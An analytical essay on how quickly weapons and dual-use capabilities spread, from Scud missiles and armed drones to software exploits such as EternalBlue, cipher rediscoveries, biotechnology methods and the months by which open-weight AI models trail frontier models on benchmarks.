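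A buyer with a willing seller needs only the money, and can skip the development, the failed tests and the search for experienced engineers. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a country-by-country survey by a British campaign group, shows how much time this saves. Indonesia worked on its own armed drone for at least seven years before cancelling it in 2022, by which time it already had Chinese ones. India gave up on its own armed drone in January 2024 after more than a decade. Niger signed a contract with Turkey in November 2021 and had six drones by the following May.

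### From the V-2 to the Scud

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in its flight and coasts the rest of the way to its target. Germany was the first to use one in war, firing the V-2 in September 1944. When Germany collapsed, the Soviet Union and the United States seized missiles, documents and engineers. Even with these, the Soviet army did not put its own copy into service until 1950, six years after the V-2 was first used.

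Most later followers bought their missiles. Egypt tried to build its own in the 1960s with German engineers and failed. It then bought the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile, and fired some at Israeli forces in October 1973. Iraq, Syria and Libya had Scuds by the end of the 1970s.

The Soviet government chose which states to sell Scuds to, but it could not control where those states sent them. Egypt passed a few to North Korea in the late 1970s or early 1980s, and North Korea flew its own version in 1984. Iran got its first Scuds from Libya in 1985, bought many more from North Korea for its war with Iraq, and later made its own. Within about fifteen years of the first Soviet sales to the Middle East, North Korea had become a second exporter, independent of Moscow.

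The usual account is that North Korea took apart the Scuds it got from Egypt and copied them. The German missile engineer Markus Schiller doubts this because North Korea tested its version only a few times before selling it, and he suspects Soviet help. If he is right, North Korea got its missiles through a second seller, and the copying was mostly a cover story. Either way, the Scud was much easier to acquire than a stealth fighter because, like the centrifuge, it did not have to match the latest model to be useful, and a missile of 1960s design could still hit a city in 1988.

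### What the missile regime delayed

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary agreement to restrict exports. According to Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), its strictest category covers any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members agree to a "strong presumption of denial" for such exports. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms.

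The regime's clearest success was the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi money and European suppliers. American pressure and the new export rules cut off much of the foreign help, and Argentina cancelled the project in the early 1990s. The regime could stop a missile program altogether in countries that depended on Western firms.

The regime did much less to hinder countries that could buy from North Korea, which never joined and went on selling missiles or missile technology to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had the same trouble with Khan, because one seller outside the rules was enough to supply the most determined buyers. The regime also came too late to stop the spread of the Scud itself, which half a dozen countries outside the Soviet bloc already had.

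The delay varied from almost nothing for Iran to a permanent stop for Argentina, so no single number of years describes it. The regime has not closed the market. Bloomberg's *New Age of Missiles, Drones Reshapes Battlefields Around the World* (2026) describes conventional ballistic missiles as spreading at unprecedented speed, though it is an introduction to an interview and gives no count.

### Shoulder-fired missiles

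Ballistic missiles need heavy launch vehicles and trained crews, which kept them out of most armed groups' reach, but one person can fire a shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missile. The Soviet army received its first model, the Strela-2, in 1968. In March 1973, guerrillas fighting Portuguese rule in what is now Guinea-Bissau began shooting down Portuguese aircraft with Soviet-supplied Strelas. The missile had taken about five years to reach its first non-state group.

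The American government did the same with the Stinger, a better missile that its own troops had received in 1981. Afghan guerrillas first fired Stingers at Soviet helicopters in September 1986, again after about five years. A superpower gave these groups the weapon because they were fighting its rival, so they did not have to steal or copy it. The length of the window therefore depended on the foreign policy of the country that held the weapon.

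After the Soviet army left Afghanistan, the CIA tried to buy back Stingers from the Afghans who had them, but several hundred were still missing in the mid-1990s. By then, other groups had acquired Strela missiles. In 2002 al-Qaeda fired two Strelas at an Israeli airliner leaving Kenya, and both missed.

### Three lags for the armed drone

Counts of armed drones usually cover remotely piloted aircraft that fly for many hours, fire weapons and return to base. The standard example is the Predator, which the United States tested with weapons early in 2001 and first used for a strike in Afghanistan that November. Drone Wars UK's *States With MALE-type Armed Drones* (2024) lists the year each of 42 states began operating such aircraft.

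| Follower | Date | Years after 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Second state (Israel) | 2004 | 3 |
| Third state and first buyer (Britain) | 2007 | 6 |
| Tenth state, by any means | 2016 | 15 |
| Tenth state to build its own | not by 2024, when there were six | more than 22 |
| Armed group with explosive one-way drones (Hezbollah) | 2006 | 5 |
| Armed group with modified hobby drones (Islamic State) | 2016 | 15 |

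*State dates from Drone Wars UK.*

Counting only the states that built the weapon, rather than all those that acquired it, makes a bigger difference for armed drones than for any other weapon so far. Of the 42 states with armed drones, 36 imported them. The other six, the United States, Israel, China, Iran, Turkey and Russia, built their own, though Russia's were not ready until 2020. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* notes that a Russian prototype crashed and burned on take-off in January 2010, and that France and Italy could not develop the technology themselves either.

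Each date is uncertain. Palestinians reported Israeli drone strikes from 2004, but Israeli officials did not admit to any until July 2022, so a count based on official statements would make Britain the second state. The date for the tenth state depends on what counts as having an armed drone. For the end of 2019, Drone Wars UK lists 16 states, while Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, give 21. A few months later, the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) confirmed only 12, out of 95 countries with military drones of any kind.

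The two dates for armed groups refer to different weapons. In 2006 Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, flew Iranian-made drones packed with explosives towards Israel, which shot them down. Weapons of that type date from the 1980s, so 2001 is not really their starting point. Islamic State's hobby drones were far cheaper and weaker than a Predator. Hezbollah had not matched the Predator after 5 years, nor had Islamic State after 15, but both had found a substitute good enough for their purposes, as the Byzantines' rivals had with naphtha.

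### Why most buyers went to China and Turkey

For ten years after the first drone strike, the United States and Israel were almost the only countries that could sell armed drones. The MTCR's strictest category covered the large American drones, and the United States sold armed ones to very few countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation* (2014) still listed only the United States, Israel and Britain as known users in combat.

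Then China, which is not a member of the regime, began to export armed drones. Pakistan carried out its first drone strike in September 2015, Iraq followed in December and Nigeria in February 2016. All three used Chinese-supplied aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A fast growing club* (2016), although Pakistan called its drone home-made.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset of drone proliferation for *Droning On*, which tried to separate countries' demand for drones from their ability to get them. Countries with territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries would get the most sophisticated ones. Both democracies and autocracies were more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes.

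Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied armed drones alone from 1994 to 2019. They found that regime type made no significant difference up to 2010, but that from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. They attribute the change to China's entry into the market. In an earlier essay, they report that three countries had armed drones before 2011 and 18 more obtained them by the end of 2019. Eleven of those 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones to only one country in the same years.

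The timing alone does not prove that China caused the change. Wars broke out in Syria and Libya in 2011 and in Yemen in 2014, Islamic State seized much of Iraq, and many of the governments involved were autocracies with new reasons to want drones. The purchases are better evidence of China's role, because countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought Chinese drones when they could not get American ones. The studies are also consistent with each other, because technological capacity decides who can have an advanced weapon when everyone must build it or persuade a reluctant ally to sell it, but matters much less once someone will sell to anyone who can pay.

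Turkey overtook China as the largest supplier of armed drones by 2021. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey accounted for 65 per cent of the sales, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. Turkey belongs to the MTCR, but its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, falls outside the regime's strictest category because it carries far less than 500 kilograms. That threshold was chosen with nuclear warheads in mind, and it did little to stop sales of a drone that needs to carry only a few small guided bombs.

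The regime and American policy may have delayed the spread of armed drones by about ten years, from 2001 to 2011. That is an upper limit, because few governments had yet seen a reason to want one. After that, the rules mainly delayed America's own allies. Italy, which had flown unarmed Predators since 2005, got American approval to arm its newer drones in 2015 but did not operate them with weapons until late 2023. Budget problems and political opposition in Italy caused part of the delay. By late 2023, Nigeria had been bombing Boko Haram with Chinese drones for more than seven years. The American government loosened its interpretation of the regime in July 2020, but CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones.

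The number of states with armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones has kept growing, though more slowly. Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread*, from late 2026, counts 54, up from 20 at the start of 2021 and 43 at the end of 2023. It suggests that growth may have slowed because Baykar is short of production capacity, because most states able to pay already have drones, or because some are waiting to see whether cheaper one-way drones are a better buy. One of the 54 is "Libya (LNA)", the faction that controls the east of the country, so the count now includes something close to an armed group.

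### Hobby drones and armed groups

Armed groups could buy drones from shops, without a government supplier. By December 2016, *Drones in Iraq and Syria* (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2016) had identified 32 types of drone over the two countries, eight of them hobby models. In October 2016, an Islamic State drone carrying explosives killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. The investigator Nick Waters counted 208 drone strikes that the group publicised in 2017.

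The Chinese company DJI, which dominates the hobby drone market, responded by changing its software so that its drones would not fly over parts of Iraq and Syria. Sellers of ordinary weapons cannot restrict where they are used after delivery. The effect of DJI's change is hard to judge, because Islamic State lost Mosul, the largest city it held, in the same year, and users could modify the software or buy other brands.

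Governments also supplied some armed groups. CNAS lists Hezbollah, the Houthis of Yemen and Palestinian Islamic Jihad among the recipients of Iranian one-way drones. From late 2023, the Houthis used drones and missiles against merchant ships in the Red Sea.

Drone use can grow quickly once the equipment is on open sale. In Colombia, drone attacks more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 38 to 149 according to data The Guardian reported, and from 61 to 333 by the defence ministry's count. By 2025 almost all the country's major armed groups were thought to have drones. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, report that violent extremist plots involving drones rose sharply over five years and that the plotters draw on what they see in war.

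### Owning a drone and using it well

*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016) argues that few countries can build an advanced drone, and that using one effectively also takes trained crews, communications links, bases and analysts to interpret the images. A state that buys only the aircraft therefore gains little from it. Gilli and Gilli make a related argument about stealth aircraft to explain why China took so long to copy them.

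The Drone Wars UK survey suggests that many of the 54 possessors of armed drones could not run a drone campaign on their own. Iraq received at least four Chinese drones in 2015, but by 2019 crashes and poor maintenance had reportedly left it with one that worked. Jordan disliked its Chinese drones and put them up for sale. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan may have bought theirs for prestige. The LNA in Libya probably relies on contractors to fly its aircraft.

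In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann predicted that drones were too vulnerable to air defences and "will not play a decisive role in interstate conflicts". Ukraine's experience with large drones fits that prediction. Its Turkish TB2s struck advancing Russian columns in the first months of the 2022 invasion, but Ukraine lost at least eight, and observers have hardly seen them since that August. American officials and Ukrainian pilots argued that Russian air defences would shoot down the bigger American Reaper too.

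Small drones turned out differently from the aircraft the Gillis wrote about, which need satellite links and airfields. They are mostly cheap, short-range aircraft built from hobby parts, and a pilot near the front can fly them without either. Goxho (2026) expects Ukraine to make seven million drones this year and attributes about three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties to drones. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2025) attributes 80 per cent of those casualties to drones, as well as 90 per cent of Russia's losses of tanks and armoured vehicles.

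Drones have still not decided the war in Ukraine, so the 2016 prediction holds on a strict reading of "decisive". According to another essay in Foreign Affairs, small drones do well there because neither side controls the air or can manoeuvre large armoured forces.

The war between the United States and Iran partly tested that explanation, because one side did control the air. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports that American forces carried out over 13,000 strikes in the 39 days of fighting from 28 February to 8 April. In the same period, it reports, Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, damaged or destroyed at least eight American aircraft and killed seven American service members. Iran's drones therefore remained useful even though its enemy controlled the air, but they did not stop the bombing.

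Paul Scharre (2026) of CNAS stresses the cost of defending against drones. A Patriot interceptor costs $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, or as little as $7,000 on some estimates, so each interception costs between 114 and 571 times as much as the target. This comparison overstates the loss, since the interceptor also saves whatever the drone would have hit. The limited stock of interceptors is a more serious problem, because the United States used about half of its Patriots in the war and replacing them will take years. Newer interceptors at around $15,000 each would remove most of the cost gap if the Pentagon could buy enough of them.

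Scharre's list of damage also includes less evidence about drones than his argument suggests. Iranian missiles, not drones, destroyed a $300 million E-3 radar aircraft and struck five refuelling planes. Iran had started its missile programme forty years earlier with second-hand Scuds from Libya, and that programme produced its most expensive successes in 2026.

Cheap drones have removed much of the industrial barrier the Gillis described and some of the need for infrastructure. The organisational barrier remains, but it now holds back the United States, the first country to have armed drones. A Pentagon programme called Replicator, announced in 2023, was meant to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly but produced hundreds. The US Army is acquiring 50,000 drones, and its target is at least a million by 2028. Ukraine, by Scharre's lower count, makes four million a year with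 an economy one-140th the size of America's. American forces avoid Chinese parts where they can, which raises their costs, and for decades their procurement system has bought small numbers of very expensive machines.

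## How fast do software exploits, ciphers and laboratory methods spread?

An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to break into a system. Unlike a drone, which an armed group has to physically obtain, an exploit is a computer file. Anyone who receives the file has the capability, and sending it to a million people takes no more effort than sending it to one. Mathematical attacks on ciphers and the techniques of laboratory biology are also information, but they are harder to use.

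Software exploits, ciphers and laboratory methods have two proliferation windows. The secret window runs from when someone first has the capability until somebody else gets it through a leak, a theft or their own discovery. It can last for decades because there is no factory or test site for outsiders to notice. The public window runs from publication until other people can use the capability. Its length depends mostly on how much of the necessary skill the published material contains. A finished exploit contains nearly all of it, while a paper on a laboratory technique leaves out much of what its writers know how to do.

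Exploits also differ from other weapons because the software's maker can disarm them with a patch, a correction that removes the flaw. The exploits then work only against computers without the patch.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a Microsoft Windows exploit that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, used for spying. According to The Washington Post's *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* (2017), some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The NSA kept using it for more than five years, so it had the exploit by early 2012.

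| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By early 2012 | The NSA has EternalBlue |
| 31 March 2016 | Buckeye, another espionage group, uses tools related to the NSA's |
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers starts to publish stolen tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues a patch |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins |

The NSA warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft, which led to the March patch, but it did not tell the public how serious the flaw was, as Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. EternalBlue had been secret for years, but it had been public for only 28 days when WannaCry struck. Criminals had built the exploit into this program, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries,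 according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. A security researcher stopped it that evening by activating a kill switch.

Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before the WannaCry attack. The National Audit Office found that England's health service had sent its hospitals critical alerts in March and April telling them to patch, but WannaCry still became the largest cyber attack the service had suffered.

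Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to "the U.S. military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", as Fortune (2017) reported. The comparison understates the leak, because a thief would have only the missiles he stole, while anyone with an internet connection could have EternalBlue the day it was published. Former officials defended the agency's choice by citing the intelligence it had gathered, which one called "unreal" in a quotation repeated by IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*.

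That defence depends on how long the NSA could expect to be the only one with such tools. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the Buckeye group was already using a version of an NSA-linked backdoor a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked theirs. To install it, the group exploited one flaw that two of the leaked tools also used and another that it had probably found for itself. Symantec does not know how the group got the backdoor, but thinks it may have rebuilt the tool from traffic captured during an NSA attack, in which case the NSA gave a rival the tool by using it. A captured exploit already works, whereas China learned little it could use from the wreck of an F-117 because it still had to build an aircraft.

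### From disclosure to attack

Most flaws become public when a researcher or the software's maker announces them, rather than through theft. Attackers then race to write an exploit before users patch. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measures the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack.

| Flaws from | Average days from patch to first attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
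| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

*Figures from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.*

The negative numbers come from zero-days, flaws that attackers used before a patch existed. In 2023 these made up 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's sample, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant takes the 2025 figure to mean that attacks now routinely start before the patch. The average combines attacks on secret flaws with attacks on published ones, so a figure of −7 days reflects how late defenders learn of flaws much more than how fast attackers exploit published ones.

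Other counts give very different results. The security firm VulnCheck recorded 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts the median time from publication to exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had used 23 per cent of the flaws by the day of publication, but 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026). For the third quarter, the security firm Rapid7 reported an average of three days, with 71 per cent of exploitation starting within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

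Rapid7's figure covers only 43 newly exploited flaws, all of them severe, and 34 let an attacker in without a password or any action by the user. VulnCheck's figure includes old and obscure flaws, a third of them in software for running websites. Any average time to attack for recent flaws comes out too short, because it leaves out attacks that have yet to happen. Late detection makes the average too long, because investigators often find an attack long after it started.

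Most published flaws are never exploited. In the first half of 2026, the newly exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded equalled 1.4 per cent of the number published. Publications rose by 45 per cent on the previous six months, partly because AI systems now find flaws, while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10 per cent. A realistic window between publication and attack is a few days for a severe flaw in an internet-facing system and months for an ordinary flaw, if it is attacked at all.

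The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). At that pace, more than half of the vulnerable systems would still be open to an attack that came 59 days after the patch was released, as WannaCry did.

### Ciphers and rediscovery

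Mathematicians in intelligence agencies have kept some discoveries secret for much longer than the NSA kept EternalBlue. Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. Public-key encryption removes that step. Anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. James Ellis, at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed the idea in 1970. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then worked out ways to do it in internal reports, which a textbook in O'Reilly's online library dates between 1973 and 1976.

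| Discovery | Found in secret | Found in public | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 |
| The cipher now called RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 |

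GCHQ said nothing in public until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers, did not know of the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ therefore kept its secret for 27 years but lost its lead after six at most. It lost the lead without any theft, because both groups were trying to solve the same problem of how to share keys.

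Differential cryptanalysis is an attack in which a codebreaker takes pairs of messages with a chosen difference and tracks how the cipher changes that difference, which reveals information about the key. In 1990 Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* applied the attack to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed and the American government had adopted for civilian use. DES scrambles data in 16 rounds. The attack broke an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer, and it was faster than trying every key on versions of up to 15 rounds.

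The full cipher held up because its designers already knew about the attack. Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to the publisher, Don Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team, told them that IBM had known about it since 1974. Coppersmith (1994) explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's safeguards meant an attacker would need more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes (a thousand terabytes) of text of their own choosing, encrypted with the victim's key. The NSA had asked IBM to keep the technique secret, according to an encyclopaedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library, which draws on the journalist Steven Levy.

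IBM's secret lasted longer than GCHQ's partly because it was so hard to infer from DES. Biham and Shamir say another cipher, FEAL, prompted the first version of their attack. During the 16 years that the secret protected DES, other designers did not know to protect their ciphers against the same attack.

Four cases are too few for a reliable average, and they are also biased. Historians can list a secret discovery only if its holder later admitted to it. An agency that found something in 1975 that no outsider has since matched has good reason to stay silent, so secret windows are probably longer, on average, than those in the table.

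### Two discoveries within months

On 5 December 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which the American standards agency adopted to resist future quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Anthropic had disclosed much more in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which endangered any system in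 use.

A simple model shows why the separate discoveries matter. Suppose a secret leaks at a rate of $\ell$ per year, and $k$ rival groups are searching, each of which finds the answer at a rate of $r$ per year. If the rates are constant, then

$$\text{expected secret window} = \frac{1}{\ell + kr}$$

Suppose a secret's leak rate is one in fifty per year, and each rival's rate of discovering it is one in twenty per year. With one rival, the secret lasts about 14 years on average, and preventing every leak would raise that to 20. With twenty rivals, it lasts just under a year, and preventing every leak would add about a week. Guarding a secret is worthwhile when few people are looking for it, as in cryptography in 1974.

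Two discoveries within months of each other suggest that $kr$ is now high, but one coincidence is weak evidence. The two searches were not fully independent, because the companies build similar models from much of the same published research and both test them on cryptography before release. Rivals with weaker models may have a much lower $r$. It is also unclear from the statement whether the companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, others with comparable models will probably find them soon. If they found different ones, there are probably more to find, and keeping these two secret protects less than it seems to. Either way, the lasting defence is to replace the vulnerable cryptography.

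Secrecy can still allow time for that replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. But they could not ask everyone else to hurry without revealing that there was something to find, and the designers of the F-117 had relied on rivals not knowing even that. The companies judged that the warning was worth that disclosure. If the weaknesses affect encryption, the switch will also come too late to protect some messages, because an eavesdropper who recorded them earlier can decrypt them once a working attack is available.

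### Laboratory methods

Biologists usually publish a new technique as soon as it works, so it is secret for almost no time. After publication, it takes far longer to spread than a software exploit does. Jackson, Sumner and colleagues (2019), in *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology*, traced 22 widely used techniques first described between 1937 and 2012. The researchers worked for the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They used papers, company histories and course materials to date each step in a technique's spread, and rated the skill and money it required at each step. "Low skill" meant no training beyond secondary-school biology.

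| Step | Median years from first description | Forecast for a technique of 2020 | Forecast for a technique of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another laboratory reproduces it | 1 | – | – |
| Companies sell materials or equipment for it | 7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Someone with a bachelor's degree can do it | 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Universities teach it in laboratory classes | 12 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Someone with school biology can do it | 13 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
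| Companies perform it for a fee | 16 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Specialists copied new techniques almost as fast as hackers copy exploits, but the techniques took about twelve more years to reach people without specialist training. The forecasts come from fitting an exponential curve to the year of invention and the number of years each step took. For school-level skill, the fitted lag shrinks by about 2.6 per cent with each later year of invention, so it halves about every 26 years. The curve for paid services falls fastest and fits the data best. Customers who can pay a company to do the work don't need the skill themselves, just as a state that buys drones doesn't need an aircraft industry.

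The forecasts are probably too short. Jackson and colleagues found no evidence that five of the 22 techniques had ever spread to people with school-level skill, and left them out of the curve. Two of the five are gene-editing methods from 2001 and 2010, while the much easier CRISPR method of 2012, which took four years, was included. The recent end of the curve therefore includes the fast case but omits the slow ones. Treating all five as unfinished up to 2018, the same correction used for nuclear projects, raises the average lag from about 16 years to about 26. That overcorrects if some of the five had spread without leaving a record. Jackson and colleagues considered the omission minor because the trend runs through the whole period, and they argued that missing evidence tends to make their dates too late. Their first point supports the claim that lags are shrinking, but not the exact figure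 of 4.3 years.

The skill ratings are also the researchers' own judgements. They counted classroom teaching as evidence that someone with little skill could perform a technique, but students in a class have prepared materials and a teacher to correct their mistakes, so they get the tacit knowledge that a person working alone would lack. Beumer's reply, *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability* (2021), objects to equating availability with access.

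Later work describes who now has access but does not measure how fast access spread. *Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security* concludes that it is no longer possible to restrict much of biotechnology's emerging capability to a small, well-governed group of trained scientists. *Extra-institutional science*, which draws on a 2021 survey of biologists who work outside institutions, found strong support among them for sharing methods freely.

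Jackson and colleagues chose all 22 techniques for their widespread use. Companies sold kits and universities designed classes because thousands of laboratories wanted them. A dangerous method with few lawful users would have no kits or classes, so its public window could be much longer than 13 years, unless somebody could put it together from ordinary techniques that already have kits.

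## How far do followers trail the AI frontier, and why is the gap so short?

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, so a model could spread as fast as a software exploit. Producing the file is much harder, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and people who know how to train on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Rival companies may match one another's closed models quickly, but the technology stays in few hands until a follower trains a comparable model and publishes its weights. Anyone can then download and alter that open-weight model, and its maker can't recall it.

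Researchers measure that window by comparing test scores. If a follower releases an open-weight model on date $D$ and it scores $S$, its lag is

$$L = D - t_S$$

where $t_S$ is the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored $S$ or more.

For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025, 187 days (about six months) earlier. The lag was shorter on cyber tasks, where GLM-5.2 was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, 131 days (a little over four months) before GLM-5.2.

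To combine tests of different difficulty into one score, CAISI borrows a method that examiners use for students. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\delta$, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

which is one half when ability equals difficulty. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, in this case from 35 models on 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In May 2026 CAISI gave the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by 14, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time.

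The lag also grows between releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used it in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* to update Epoch AI's estimate from the previous October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version covering only cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models on 70 short cyber tasks and on cyber ranges,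 which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) averaged the lags on 18 benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka used a single index from the same company.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general index | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 |
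| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | general index | 4 |
| Dborin, June 2026 | average of 18 benchmarks | just under 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | cyber skills | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general index | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

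Much of the disagreement arises because a developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, which inflates its score. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that it considered uncontaminated, estimated eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42 per cent on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60. A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found a similar pattern, with open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

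A smaller bias in the other direction can make open-weight models look weaker than they are. Testers often rent these models from hosting companies, and a fault in the host's set-up can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce the developers' results. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it did not tune its set-up to them.

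The lag also depends on the kind of task. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short cyber tasks but almost seven months behind on its cyber ranges. In one 32-step attack on a simulated company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, the model did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

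CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six between its two reports, but the drop may reflect little progress by the followers. GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight tests they shared. The later set of tests also left out abstract puzzles from the earlier set, on which V4 Pro had scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 had scored 79.

Small errors in a model's score also affect the estimated lag. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, so the frontier moves about 2 points a month. The uncertainty range for a typical model extends about 3 points below its score, or about six weeks of progress at that rate. The increase in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four is therefore too small to show that the gap widened.

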